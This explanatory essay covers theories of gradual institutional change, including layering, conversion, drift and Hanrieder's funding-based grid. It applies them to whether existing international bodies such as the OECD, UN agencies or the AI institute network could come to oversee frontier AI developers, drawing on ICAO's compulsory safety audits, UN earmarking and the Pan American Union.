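# How international bodies gain new functions by layering, conversion and drift, and whether these routes could lead to oversight of frontier AI

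## How institutions change without being replaced, and what oversight would require

Gradual institutional change occurs when an organization or set of rules comes to do something new without being abolished and replaced. Political scientists describe several routes. In layering, members add new rules, programmes or funds on top of the old ones. In conversion, they use an existing rule for a new purpose without changing its wording. In drift, a rule's effect changes without any decision, because circumstances change while the rule stays the same. International bodies in aviation, finance and arms inspection have all gained or lost functions in these ways.

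The same routes are relevant to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. No treaty has created an international body to oversee frontier developers, the companies that build these systems, though many writers have proposed one. In *International AI Institutions*, Maas and Villalobos (2023) reviewed 49 proposals for new AI institutions, but conceded that trends in world politics often push states to extend existing norms or adapt existing institutions instead. The practical question is then whether any of the forums that governments already have, such as the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), the network of national AI institutes and the United Nations, could come to exercise real oversight. A forum here means any standing setting in which governments deal with an issue together, with or without a treaty or a staff.

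### Where an international body gets its powers

Governments usually set up an international body in one of two ways. They can sign and ratify a founding treaty, which is binding and defines the body's powers, or their leaders and ministers can issue a declaration, communiqué or memorandum of understanding, which records what they expect of one another but creates no legal duty. *Cooperation under Autonomy* (Vabulas and Snidal 2020), a study of how states organize without treaties, treats these as two ends of a spectrum. At the formal end, a body such as the United Nations has a treaty and a permanent, independent secretariat. The G20, a group of large economies, is at the informal end and has neither, so officials from its rotating chair act as a temporary secretariat.

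The founding document sets only the outer limits of what a body can do. What it does in a given year depends on its members' votes, its voting rule, its secretariat and its budget, and it can carry out very little of its mandate without staff or money. Where members decide by consensus, a single objector can stop a decision. The secretariat's staff draft the papers, collect the data and, in some bodies, carry out inspections. Vabulas and Snidal note that a secretariat can develop its own aims, which states sometimes want (when they need a neutral party or help making their promises credible) and sometimes go to some lengths to avoid. The budget combines regular dues with voluntary contributions, much of which donors earmark for purposes they choose.

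Founding treaties are hard to amend because members have to repeat much of the original process. Article 108 of the United Nations Charter requires a two-thirds vote of the General Assembly, then ratification by two thirds of the member states, including all five permanent members of the Security Council. Ratification depends on national politics, so a few legislatures can hold up a change that most governments support. Reopening the text for one purpose also lets every member raise other grievances. A declaration is easier to rewrite, but the new version is still not binding. A government that wants an existing body to do something new will therefore look first for a way to do it without amending the founding text.

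### Origins of the typology

For a long time, the main theories of institutions explained little about such workarounds. In *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change*, Mahoney and Thelen find the same gap in three schools. Sociological accounts treat institutions as habits that people take for granted, rational-choice accounts as equilibria in which nobody gains by acting differently, and historical accounts as the legacy of past political struggles, which tend to entrench the winners. All three explain well why institutions last, but they tend to attribute change to an outside shock that breaks the old arrangement and makes room for a new one.

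The British House of Lords does not fit that picture well. The Labour Party, founded in 1900, wanted to abolish it and repeatedly had the chance, but never did. Instead, a Liberal government cut the chamber's powers in 1911, a Conservative one added life peers in 1958, and a Labour one removed most of the hereditary members around 2000. By the 2000s, this former aristocratic stronghold had become a notable defender of civil liberties. None of these reforms looks like a rupture, so a theory that explains change only through ruptures would miss this one.

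Several scholars developed the terms used to describe gradual institutional change. Thelen (1999), in *Historical Institutionalism in Comparative Politics*, argued against studying stability and change as separate subjects. Mahoney and Thelen credit the idea of layering to Eric Schickler's 2001 book on the US Congress and to a 2003 essay by Thelen, which they also credit for conversion. They credit drift to Jacob Hacker, who wrote about cutbacks in the American welfare state in a chapter of *Beyond Continuity* (2005). In the introduction to that volume, its editors, Streeck and Thelen (2005), criticized colleagues for either understating how much rich democracies were changing or treating every change as a minor adjustment. They also listed types of gradual change, and Mahoney and Thelen built on that list at the end of the decade with a theory of when each type occurs. Fioretos (2011), in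 *Historical Institutionalism in International Relations*, then argued for using this tradition to study change and continuity in the international system.

Mahoney and Thelen argue that institutions can change without a shock because rules distribute resources and influence unequally, which gives people a lasting reason to fight over them. No rule covers every case, and the people who apply a rule are often not the people who wrote it. This leaves room for interpretation, which they call discretion. Their best example is the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which Congress created in 1964 as part of a compromise that left it weak more or less on purpose. Its officials then worked with civil rights groups to bring cases, the courts read the law broadly, and the country ended up with one of the strongest affirmative action regimes in the world.

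### The four modes of change

Mahoney and Thelen sort institutional change into layering, conversion, drift and displacement, according to what happens to the old rules and whether anyone introduces new ones.

| | Displacement | Layering | Drift | Conversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do the old rules go? | Yes | No | No | No |
| Does anyone neglect the old rules? | – | No | Yes | No |
| Does the impact or enactment of the old rules change? | – | No | Yes | Yes |
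| Does anyone introduce new rules? | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Displacement replaces old rules with new ones. It can happen suddenly, in a revolution, or slowly, as in China and Cuba, where market institutions grew up in competition with state control and drew more and more people away from it. For AI, displacement would mean a new agency taking over from the existing forums.

Layering adds new rules while leaving the old ones in place. For example, when a government adds vouchers to a public school system, the neighbourhood schools remain, but over the years the vouchers may reduce the enrolment and local funding those schools depend on.

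Drift happens when a rule's text stays the same while circumstances change. Japan's Liberal Democratic Party left parliamentary seats where they were as voters moved to the cities, which helped keep it in power. Somebody usually benefits from an outdated rule and may deliberately leave it unrevised.

Conversion also keeps the formal rules, but people actively use them for a different purpose. The YMCA began with a mainly religious mission. As society became more secular, new leaders redirected it toward general community work.

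The second row of the table separates drift from conversion. In both, an unchanged rule comes to have a different effect, but in drift someone lets that happen, while in conversion someone makes it happen. The "No" under layering in the third row is harder to accept as it stands, because Mahoney and Thelen describe layering as new rules that change how the original ones shape behaviour. The table probably records the initial move and not its later consequences. Real cases therefore tend to mix the modes. For example, members may add a small programme to an organization, and ten years later its staff may be reading the original mandate in the light of that programme. Which mode is available at the start depends on how strong the opponents are and how much discretion the rules allow.

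### Two meanings of "without a founding treaty"

The phrase "without a founding treaty" can describe two quite different situations, and arguments about AI often slide between them.

One route is for an organization that already has a treaty to take on the work, without governments signing a new treaty for AI. The OECD, the United Nations and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) all rest on treaties. Anything their members add can draw on commitments that states have already ratified, as well as an existing budget and staff.

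In the other, the forum has no treaty basis. The Missile Technology Control Regime, through which 35 states coordinate their export controls, describes itself as an informal political understanding that imposes no legal obligations. Such arrangements are common. Vabulas and Snidal count 149 bodies that have neither a treaty nor a secretariat. Roger and Rowan (2022), in *The New Terrain of Global Governance*, use a wider definition that includes any organization founded on a non-binding instrument, and find that these make up a third of all international organizations in operation. Some bodies have a secretariat but no treaty, while the Eurogroup, where the finance ministers of the euro countries meet, has had a treaty basis since 2009 but has no secretariat.

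In Vabulas and Snidal's data, 32 percent of informal bodies deal mainly with security, compared with 4 percent of formal organizations. States seem to like informal bodies for such matters because they keep control of their own decisions and can talk without leaving a written record. Governments may also share sensitive facts about AI more freely in private, unrecorded meetings. But a forum designed so that nobody in it can act independently is limited in its oversight, because it has nobody to send to check a member's claims when another member doubts them.

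How much a precedent shows about another body therefore depends partly on which existing duty, if any, the new function was based on. If a treaty-based aviation agency began to audit its members' safety regulators, that would be useful evidence about what the OECD or a United Nations agency might do, since they too have a treaty to build on. It would be much weaker evidence about the network of AI institutes, which has none. Success by a body with no treaty would be better evidence about the network, provided that whatever made states comply in that case also exists for AI. The network may be even less formal than the G20. Vabulas and Snidal exclude from their count networks of lower-level officials who cannot make broad political commitments for their states, and a network of technical institutes looks much like one of those.

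### Five oversight functions

People use the word "oversight" loosely and can easily mistake attendance at international meetings for it. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) includes among its indicators membership of the AI safety institute network, hosting of international conferences, joint evaluations and cross-border investigations. A government could join the network and host conferences without any developer having disclosed anything.

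A stricter yardstick has five functions: obtaining non-public information, setting standards, checking claims independently, attaching consequences to failure, and responding to incidents. The list is this reference's own, drawn from published inventories. The most useful inventory, *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), names eight functions. Four concern science and the spread of technology: safety research, building consensus on risks, developing frontier AI and widening access to it. The yardstick leaves these out because a body could do all four and have no say over what a developer does. The other four are setting standards, helping countries to implement them, monitoring compliance and controlling inputs such as chips. Help with implementation is valuable, but it is assistance rather than oversight. Control of inputs matters here mainly as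 a possible penalty. Monitoring is split in two because receiving a report and finding out whether it is true are different tasks.

**Obtaining non-public information** comes first, because the developer holds most of the relevant facts. A developer might have to register a large training run before starting it and hand over the results of its own tests for dangerous capabilities, including any it would rather not publish. Ho and colleagues place self-reporting among the least intrusive forms of monitoring.

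**Setting standards** means deciding what counts as safe enough. A standard might fix how much help a model may give an amateur trying to make a pathogen before the developer has to add safeguards or hold the model back. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes an AI agency on the nuclear model, and standards that cover risk thresholds, information security and the content of safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe. Ho and colleagues point out that international standard-setting is slow, whereas a model at the frontier one year is outdated and widely available the next.

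**Checking claims independently** means having someone other than the developer verify them. Under the 2025 proposal, agency auditors would enter a data centre and run their own tests, though the proposal acknowledges that nobody has yet worked out how to do this without leaking secrets. In a milder version, already used in aviation and anti-money-laundering, an international body reviews whether governments have adopted good rules and enforce them. This checks the regulator rather than the company, so it is limited by what the regulator can see. Ho and colleagues expect agreement to get harder as monitoring gets more intrusive, which suggests that existing forums will find the milder version easier to achieve.

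**Attaching consequences to failure** gives a developer or a government a reason to care about the findings. Countries could refuse AI imports from any jurisdiction that lacks an international certificate, much as states can keep out flights from countries that fall short on aviation safety. The forum can publish a finding and leave states, markets or other bodies to act on it, an arrangement called outside enforcement below.

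**Responding to incidents** comes from Maas and Villalobos, not from the list of eight functions. They treat emergency response as a separate institutional model and found relatively few proposals for it. If an AI agent under test in one country broke into computers in another, somebody would have to alert the other governments, establish what happened and get the same fix to everyone who runs the model. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in robots and other machines, lists what that would take, including common incident categories, compatible event records and safety notices that cross borders. For the categories, *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) points to the IAEA's scale for rating nuclear events.

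No single forum has to perform all five functions. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes the possibility that AI governance will become a "regime complex", a set of overlapping institutions with none in charge. One body might then write the standards while another checks compliance with them. Such a complex could still leave some functions unfilled. When Ho and colleagues mapped existing international efforts in 2023, they found several bodies working on consensus, a couple working on standards, and export controls on chips, but nothing for monitoring compliance. They left open whether new institutions or evolved versions of existing ones should fill the gaps.

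## What decides which route is open: vetoes, discretion and money

Mahoney and Thelen argue that two conditions limit which modes of change are open to, for example, a government that wants an existing forum to test AI models. The first is the strength of the veto possibilities, or how well defenders of the existing rules can block a change. A single powerful actor may hold a veto, or a proposal may need approval at many points. Veto power also varies by institution. An independent central bank may be able to stop a financial reform but have no say over welfare. The second condition is how much discretion the rules leave to the people who apply them. A law that pays unemployment benefit to people "actively seeking work", for example, leaves officials to decide what counts as seeking.

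Combining the two gives four cells. Mahoney and Thelen pair each with the kind of actor most likely to bring the change about.

| | Little discretion | Much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong vetoes** | Layering (subversives) | Drift (parasitic symbionts) |
| **Weak vetoes** | Displacement (insurrectionaries) | Conversion (opportunists) |

### The reasons for each cell

Strong vetoes and little discretion favour layering. Reformers cannot remove the old rule, and its wording is too precise to reinterpret, but they may be able to add a new rule beside it that the veto does not cover. Across Europe, Social Democrats have kept conservatives from dismantling public pensions but have not been able to stop them from adding voluntary supplementary schemes, which conservatives hope will gradually shift the balance away from the public system.

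The table places drift where vetoes are strong and officials have wide discretion. Defenders can use a veto to keep a rule on the books, but not to make anyone fund, enforce or update it. Officials with enough discretion can then let the rule lapse without breaking it. Mahoney and Thelen cite the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration, whose results have varied enormously between presidents, depending on how vigorously it enforced the same laws. But discretion may matter less here than the table implies. The allocation of seats in Japan's parliament left officials little to interpret, yet it still drifted as voters moved to the cities.

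If vetoes are weak and the rules leave little room for interpretation, reformers have no ambiguity to exploit but face little opposition, so they can replace the rules outright. This route, called displacement, is almost by definition closed in a forum that works by consensus.

Mahoney and Thelen expect conversion where vetoes are weak and discretion is wide. Their example is the commerce clause of the US Constitution, a single line that gives Congress power to regulate trade with foreign nations and among the states. Reformers relied on it to strengthen labour rights during the New Deal and civil rights in the 1960s. Since the 1990s, the Supreme Court has also used it to limit what Congress can do.

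The example fits its cell poorly, because Mahoney and Thelen put conversion under weak vetoes and American reformers face unusually many veto points. Mahoney and Thelen assume that defenders who can block a new rule can also block a new reading of an old one, which is not always true. Capoccia notes in *When do institutions “bite”?* that reformers may be most drawn to courts and agencies when powerful opponents have made the formal rules hard to change. In an international body, members may need consensus to amend a mandate, while the secretariat applies it every day without a vote. Conversion can then remain open even if members can easily block changes to the text, because they have less power to block new ways of applying it.

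### The four change agents

Mahoney and Thelen classify agents by whether they want to preserve the institution and whether they obey its rules. These types are roles, so the same government can play different ones in different bodies.

Insurrectionaries want the institution gone and do not always follow its rules. They campaign openly and prefer to replace it quickly. Subversives also want it gone, but they follow its rules and hide how much change they want. For example, under Brazil's military government, health activists worked inside a centralized system and built municipal services at its edges. When democracy returned, those services became the basis of a universal, decentralized system. Outsiders tend to notice subversives late, because subversives avoid open alliances with the institution's critics.

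Parasitic symbionts depend on an institution but act against its purpose. In Kenya, con men were able to sell forged land documents only because people trusted the genuine ones. Politicians who might have stopped the fraud traded protection for political support, and the land registry slowly lost its credibility. Mutualistic symbionts, by contrast, break the letter of a rule to serve its spirit and usually strengthen the institution.

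Opportunists have no settled view on whether the institution should last, and they use whatever it offers. In 1982, for example, France's Socialist government passed the Auroux laws to strengthen trade unions by giving workers more say in their workplaces. Employers used ambiguities in the text to set up company-level representation that competed with the unions, and the unions ended up weaker. Most of the time, however, opportunists do nothing because opposing the rules takes effort, and their inaction helps the institution's defenders. They join a campaign for change once they think it will win. Many governments in an AI forum, particularly those with no frontier developers of their own, may be in roughly this position.

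### Votes and material power in international organizations

The table leaves out money, a serious gap for bodies that depend on their members' contributions. *Gradual change in international organisations* (Hanrieder, 2014) fills this gap with a second grid. Hanrieder criticises principal-agent theory, which treats an international organization as an agent carrying out what its member states, the principals, have formally agreed. The theory works well enough when the states with the votes also have the resources, but often they do not. Many United Nations bodies give each state one vote, so a majority of small states can outvote the countries that provide most of the funding. Even in the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund, where votes are weighted, the rules favour weaker states relative to their actual power.

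Hanrieder therefore asks whether a coalition of states that wants reform controls the formal decision, and whether it holds the material power that matters for the organization's work. For a body that provides services, such as UNICEF, that power is mostly money. For NATO it is military force, and for the World Trade Organization it is the size of a member's market.

| | Reformers control the formal decision | Reformers do not control it |
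|---|---|---|
| **Reformers hold the material power** | Directed reform | Layering |
| **Reformers lack it** | Organizational drift | Bureaucratic agency |

In the 1990s, the World Bank's main donors called on it to build environmental principles into its development projects, and withheld financial contributions to press the point. The Bank changed its lending significantly. Because weighted voting gave the donors control over decisions as well as money, no one needed to work around the formal rules. Hanrieder takes the case from a 2003 study by Daniel Nielson and Michael Tierney, who used it to support principal-agent theory, and she agrees that the theory fits here.

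Reformers who have resources but do not control an organization's decisions tend to fund additions outside the core work they cannot change. In the 1960s, for instance, donors financed a special programme on human reproduction at the World Health Organization (WHO) after Catholic states had opposed work on population.

In the opposite case, small states win the vote and the powerful ones stop paying or turn to other organizations, as happened in disputes at UNESCO and the WHO. The organization loses influence over its field, which Hanrieder calls organizational drift. If no coalition of states is pushing for change, the staff take the initiative. They may adapt routinely within the mandate, or they may expand it to serve their own interests. Hanrieder argues that staff are likely to matter more in this case than in the others, but not that they matter only here.

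### Where the two grids disagree

The two accounts use "drift" for different processes. In Mahoney and Thelen's version, a rule stays as it is because members block or neglect an update. In Hanrieder's, members adopt a change, often a bold one, without the support of those who could make it work, and the organization weakens because powerful states react to it. She draws an explicit analogy with the older concept, but the conditions are close to opposite.

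Mahoney and Thelen also disagree with Hanrieder about conversion. They treat it as an outcome with its own conditions. She leaves it off her grid because she thinks different actors always use the same rules differently. She is surely right that some reinterpretation goes on all the time, but its direction and extent vary, as the history of the commerce clause shows, and treating it as a constant cannot explain why. Her grid is therefore little help in judging whether an existing body could stretch its mandate to cover frontier AI, though it suggests that staff have the most room to act when members are inactive.

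Hanrieder's categories and those of Mahoney and Thelen also differ, less obviously, over directed reform. Hanrieder places displacement under this heading, as one form of negotiated change. Yet the World Bank's donors displaced little. They added environmental requirements to lending that continued, which Mahoney and Thelen might well class as layering. Hanrieder classifies this kind of change by who controlled it, and Mahoney and Thelen by what happened to the rules, so a case can carry a label from each without contradiction.

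### A worked example

Suppose a forum decides by consensus. Several rich members want compulsory testing of frontier models before release and are willing to pay for it, but one powerful member opposes it.

On Mahoney and Thelen's grid, the consensus rule gives the opponent a strong veto, so the outcome depends on how much room the mandate leaves for interpretation. If the forum's mandate is only to collect and publish national statistics on AI, the staff have little to interpret, and the likely route is layering. The rich members accept the mandate as it is and add a voluntary testing programme beside it. If they hope the programme will eventually make the old forum irrelevant, they are what Mahoney and Thelen call subversives.

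If the same forum has a broad mandate to "promote the safe development of AI", the grid predicts drift. Models become more capable, but the members cannot agree on what promoting safety now requires, so the mandate's text stays the same. The opponent only has to refuse each proposed update. It would be a parasitic symbiont if it also cited its membership as proof that somebody was overseeing its companies. The staff might try conversion instead, by arguing that the mandate already covers testing. Whether they succeed depends on which decisions the opponent can veto. If members have to approve the work programme and budget by consensus every year, the opponent can block the new interpretation as easily as a new rule.

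Hanrieder's grid points to layering however the mandate is worded, because the reformers have money but do not control the decision. With the broad mandate, the other grid points to drift instead. Both could be right, because the core mandate could stay unchanged for years while a separate unit, funded by earmarked contributions, did the testing.

Such a unit could obtain information from developers that chose to cooperate and independently check some of their claims. It could not make testing compulsory without the opponent's consent.

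Money pays for testers and computers, but the testers also need access to the models, which may matter more than money. If the opponent is home to the leading developers and discourages them from taking part, the rich members have neither the votes nor the most important material resource, and the outcome depends on the staff. The rich members would be in a stronger position if they had large markets that the developers did not want to lose.

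Changing the voting rule would not necessarily help. Under majority voting, the reformers could adopt compulsory testing over the opponent's objection. The opponent could then keep its developers out of the testing or leave the forum, as the United States and the United Kingdom left UNESCO for a time in the 1980s. The stronger rule would then apply to fewer of the important models.

### Telling the routes apart in evidence

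Real cases are harder to classify than invented ones, because their facts have to be established. In *From metaphors to measures*, Rocco and Thurston (2013) argued that work on drift, conversion and layering had not produced clear empirical indicators for distinguishing them. They set out observable indicators for several mechanisms of gradual change and checked them against existing research in political economy. Applying their approach to an international forum means looking for the evidence each route would leave in the record, which can mostly be worked out from the definitions.

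Layering should leave something new and dated, such as a resolution, a programme or a budget line, while the old text remains in force. Conversion leaves the text unchanged, but there should be a point after which people used it differently, and somebody who argued for the new use. A legal opinion, a revised questionnaire or a new type of case would be good evidence of conversion.

Drift is the hardest route to document because the organization may have done nothing. An analyst has to show that outside conditions changed enough to alter the rule's effect. Evidence that someone noticed the change at the time helps a great deal, as does a proposal to update the rule that members rejected or quietly dropped.

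Suppose that members of the invented forum must report every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Developers then learn to build equally capable models with less. If the threshold stays the same and reports dwindle while capabilities rise, the rule has drifted. If the members add a second threshold based on dangerous capabilities, they have layered. If the secretariat keeps the rule's wording but starts to count computing power used after the initial training, it has converted the rule. All three could happen within a few years, so it makes more sense to classify each change separately than to give the forum a single label.

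Weak enforcement is hard to classify under any scheme. It looks like drift if a regulator has lost its inspectors through neglect, but is closer to conversion if a government has appointed a director who means to use the agency's discretion to go easy on industry. The enforcement figures could be identical in both cases, so appointments, internal guidance and budget requests are more likely to show the difference.

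Mahoney and Thelen point out that many gradual changes become apparent only over a longer period than researchers usually examine. A forum's pilot programme may seem minor after two years but have become its main activity after ten.

### Do the labels predict anything?

Better indicators would make the labels more accurate but not predictive. A critic can fairly object that the grids sort cases after the event. If a researcher decides that vetoes were strong because reform failed, no case can count against the theory. Discretion is at least as hard to assess, because, as Capoccia observes, it is difficult to measure except where a rule sets a precise number, such as a minimum wage.

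Hanrieder largely concedes the point, describing her concepts as "thinking tools" for researchers to refine rather than fully specified hypotheses. Mahoney and Thelen, by contrast, want to go beyond classification to causal propositions. They anticipate the objection and reply that only studying concrete cases can show whether the propositions hold.

That reply is reasonable as long as researchers rate the vetoes and the discretion before they look at the outcome, because the theory can then be proved wrong. Repeated displacement in bodies with strong vetoes would count against it, and the Japanese seat map and the commerce clause already fit poorly with a strict reading of the table. International organizations suit such a test fairly well, since most of them have written voting rules. Until someone runs it on a large set of cases, the grids are more useful for identifying closed routes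 than for forecasting which open route governments will take. They also don't estimate how long a change will take, which is a considerable omission for a technology that moves as fast as frontier AI.

### When institutions block gradual change

Capoccia criticizes this literature more fundamentally, for focusing so much on reformers that it makes institutions seem easy to reshape. In his view, vetoes and discretion explain only part of why institutions change. Much of the change comes from below, when people stop complying with rules or reinterpret them, and when social coalitions shift. Existing institutions can resist both pressures.

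Rules can resist reinterpretation when many connected rules use the same categories in the same way. People get used to thinking in those categories, reformers who challenge them look radical, and judges and officials who care about their reputations stick to the accepted reading. Post-war Germany is the main example. Since 1949, the constitution, statutes and court rulings have all separated legitimate politics from attacks on the "liberal-democratic fundamental order", in areas ranging from party bans to the vetting of civil servants. These basic categories survived despite controversy. The vetting caused an international row in the 1970s, and the Constitutional Court upheld it in 1975. In 2001, the government and parliament asked the court to dissolve a far-right party. The case collapsed because the police had infiltrated the party with informants, but a majority of the judges had wanted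 to proceed, and the authorities later tried again.

Incumbents can also resist a new coalition by controlling when a decision is made. Public attention to a technical subject rises after a scandal and then fades, so they can promise reform, set up a committee and wait. In the Netherlands in the mid-1990s, unusually heavy press coverage led the government to propose less protection for companies' large shareholders. Negotiations with the managers' associations took two years and ended close to the managers' position. By then the press had lost interest, and lobbying kept even the compromise from becoming law. French governments responded similarly to a series of scandals over executive pay in the 2000s, repeatedly handing the matter to industry committees and self-regulation.

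Control of timing is probably the more relevant of the two for AI. The term "frontier AI" is recent, and few connected sets of rules have had time to entrench it. But testing standards are technical, and governments depend on developers' expertise to write them. After a serious incident, the opponent in the invented forum might not need its veto. It could welcome the idea of testing, propose an expert group with many industry members, and let the group deliberate until ministers had turned to other issues.

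Mahoney and Thelen have a partial answer. They never claimed that change is easy, and they argue that an institution's beneficiaries must continually mobilize support to keep it stable. Their category of opportunists also helps explain why the status quo is easier to defend than to overturn. Capoccia wants to extend theories of gradual change, not abandon them, and he accepts that delaying reform has something in common with drift. He adds a practical question that neither grid contains, which is who controls the agenda once the first burst of attention has passed.

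Hall (2009), in *Historical Institutionalism in Rationalist and Sociological Perspective*, offers a simpler reason why institutions can stay stable even when nobody obstructs change. Actors who would gain from a new rule today may still reject it because they cannot foresee how it will affect them on other issues later. Experience elsewhere can reduce that uncertainty. Hall cites Alan Jacobs's research on pension reform, in which policymakers preferred schemes that had a track record and resembled ones they already knew. If governments think about AI in the same way, they will more readily accept an addition that has already worked in another international body.

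## Layering: adding programmes, audits and mandates to an existing body

Much of what international bodies do today began as additions that seemed minor. Governments that cannot change the core of an organization can often add something beside it, because at first nobody has to give anything up. The consequences come later, as with the World Health Organization's programme on human reproduction.

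The Vatican and Catholic member states opposed population planning at the WHO, so by the 1960s supporters of population planning had turned to a "special" programme alongside the organization's main work. Opponents could tolerate this more easily, presumably because it left the WHO's regular work unchanged and they did not have to fund it. Hanrieder attributes the programme's relative independence from the WHO's ordinary decisions and procedures mainly to its voluntary funding. A member that disliked the programme could not stop it by voting down a line in the regular budget.

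A unit with its own funds can also grow without the whole membership's approval. By the early 2010s, the World Bank ran more than 1,000 trust funds, which donors financed individually and which had only loose ties to its core structures. Additions like these can become more important than the core. Hanrieder points out that they can replace older institutions, or make them irrelevant, without anyone formally abolishing them.

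Some layers are also rules. Many of the International Labour Organization's conventions were going unratified by its members. In 1998, it kept those conventions and added a general declaration on fundamental rights at work, with its own monitoring and review. States can block layering if they anticipate it. When they created the World Trade Organization in 1994, they required every member to accept the agreements as a single package, so that none could accept only some and add others separately.

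### How earmarking weakened the vote at the United Nations

Earmarked funding has changed who makes decisions across the United Nations, not just in a single WHO programme. In 2021, donors earmarked 61 percent of the UN's total budget of $60 billion, and nearly 80 percent of contributions to the UN Development System, the programmes, funds and agencies that deliver aid and run projects. *How Funding Sidelined Multilateralism at the United Nations* (Graham, 2024) traces this shift to small changes in the funding rules around the 1960s, though most accounts date it to the 1990s.

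The UN began to expand its technical assistance through two funds that relied on voluntary contributions. Donors had more influence over these funds than over the regular budget because they could decide how much to give. But the rules prohibited earmarks, so a governing body of member states decided where the money went. The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP), which succeeded the two funds, also prohibited earmarks until 1967.

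The states behind the change, including the Netherlands and Sweden, had offered money for specific purposes. They wanted to add to their general contributions so that the UN could do more. According to Graham, they did not intend to move control over spending from the members to the donors. Decades later, other governments used the same permission to give earmarked money instead of general contributions, often to limit what the UN did.

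Earmarking can reduce how much money the members control by vote, even if the voting rules stay the same. Suppose each country has one vote and a programme has $100 million, none of it earmarked. A majority of the members controls all of it. If donors later earmark $80 million, the same majority controls only $20 million.

It is unclear how novel the 1967 decision was. Since 1950, the UN's general financial regulations had allowed donors to give money for a stated purpose, so the UNDP's prohibition may have been the exception, and lifting it a return to normal practice. That makes the outcome look less accidental than Graham suggests, though it does not change how donors later used the rule. The new stream of money was a layer, but its later use in place of general funds was closer to conversion.

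Such a change is hard to reverse even when its problems are widely recognised. UN agencies have complained for twenty years that earmarked money is unpredictable, distorts their priorities and raises their costs, and many donors agree. In 2018, members adopted a Funding Compact that called for a higher share of general contributions, but the share has since fallen. Graham expects any rebalancing would probably leave the UN with less money overall, because governments value earmarked contributions as a substitute for giving aid directly.

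### When weaker members gain from layering

In both of these cases, rich states used additions to get around the votes of poorer ones. In the early Pan American Union, poorer states used additions to gain a share of control. *Compensatory Layering and the Birth of the Multipurpose Multilateral IGO* (Long and Schulz, 2022) describes how Latin American governments turned an office run by the US State Department into what Long and Schulz consider the first international organization with many purposes and broadly shared control, well before the League of Nations.

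It began as the Commercial Bureau of the American Republics, which a conference in Washington set up in 1890 to collect and publish trade information. Its annual budget of $36,000 covered a director, a few clerks and translators, a messenger and a porter. The United States controlled it, and Latin American members soon objected. In 1893, Argentina, Colombia and Mexico announced plans to leave, and their departure would have made the bureau unsustainable. Informal consultation kept them in but did not satisfy them. In 1896, Latin American diplomats pressed the Secretary of State for reform, and the Mexican minister leaked their complaints to the American press.

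The United States did not want to surrender control of the bureau, so it agreed to share some of it and offered a wider mandate. Negotiations in 1896 led to a committee to oversee the bureau and a recommendation that it cover all subjects relating to economic life. A conference in Mexico City in 1901–02 opened the governing board to every member's diplomatic representative in Washington, although the US Secretary of State remained chair. The conference also added a library and technical cooperation, and charged the bureau with carrying out its resolutions. By 1910, the trade office had become the Pan American Union.

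Long and Schulz call this compensatory layering. A powerful state keeps most of its control and compensates the others by letting the organization do more. Each concession becomes the starting point for the next round of bargaining. They expect this only when three conditions hold. Members must regard the organization as the natural place to cooperate, with few alternatives. Power among them must be very unequal, so that one state can pay for the organization and the others cannot easily build their own. Members must also disagree about its design.

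They derived these conditions from the same case they use to illustrate them, so the conditions remain a hypothesis. Their comparison with Europe is suggestive, though. Several European powers could sponsor organizations, so single-purpose bodies multiplied and none became the obvious place to bargain. AI governance, with its many competing forums, looks more like Europe in the 1890s than like the Americas. Governments without frontier developers may struggle to win concessions in a forum if the powerful members can meet elsewhere.

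### How aviation gained compulsory safety audits

An addition can also let an organization check whether governments keep their promises. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, added such a check in the 1990s and made it compulsory within a few years. Under its founding treaty, the Chicago Convention of 1944, ICAO adopts standards on matters such as pilots' licences, aircraft maintenance and air traffic control. Each state must put these standards into national law and supervise its own airlines, a task known as safety oversight.

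For almost fifty years, ICAO had no regular way of finding out whether states were meeting their obligations. In 1992, its Assembly, the meeting of all member states, noted concerns that some states might be having difficulty doing so and called on others to help with money and expertise. Three years later, several states complained that ICAO had no mechanism for ensuring that everyone complied. ICAO responded by setting up a small programme, funded by voluntary contributions from member states, to assess states that agreed to be assessed.

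ICAO's *Evolution from voluntary assessment to mandatory audits* records 67 voluntary assessments within two years, covering a little over a third of the membership. The results were bad enough to confirm a worldwide problem. In November 1997, the heads of national aviation authorities met in Montreal to discuss the results and made 38 recommendations, including compulsory audits of every state. The ICAO Assembly endorsed and funded the audits in 1998, in Resolution A32-11. The trade journalist Warwick, reporting on the meeting, described the audits of all 185 members as the organization's first "enforcement" powers. The audits began in January 1999.

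Two design details mattered a great deal. ICAO moved funding for the audits from voluntary contributions to its regular budget, reasoning that every state would then face the same criteria and methods. It also drafted a standard audit agreement and required all members to sign it unchanged, which prevented governments from negotiating individual exemptions.

Scope and publicity then grew in stages:

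| | States covered | Subjects | Access to the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1996–98** | Volunteers | Personnel licensing, aircraft operations, airworthiness | The assessed state only |
| **From 1999** | All members | The same three subjects | Full results for the audited state, a summary for all members |
| **From 2004–05** | All members | All safety-related parts of the standards | Full report for all members, a summary for the public |

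In 2007, members asked for a further way to flag "significant safety concerns", meaning failures of oversight serious enough to need immediate correction. ICAO would tell all members about any that a state left unresolved, and in 2010 the Assembly instructed ICAO's Council to find a way to tell the public too. Since 2013, ICAO has monitored states continuously rather than relying on a fixed cycle of audits. According to ICAO's *The Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme*, an audit in South Africa in March 2023 was the thousandth activity under the programme.

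### The part played by American pressure

ICAO's own histories explain the audits as a response to members' concerns and leave out a likely source of pressure, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). By the mid-1990s, the FAA was already assessing other countries' regulators against ICAO's standards. It places a country in Category 1 if its regulator complies and in Category 2 if it does not. A poor rating is costly because the United States is the largest market for air services. Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024), a collection of essays by outside experts on international bodies, includes a chapter by David Heffernan and Rachel Schwartz on how the ratings work.

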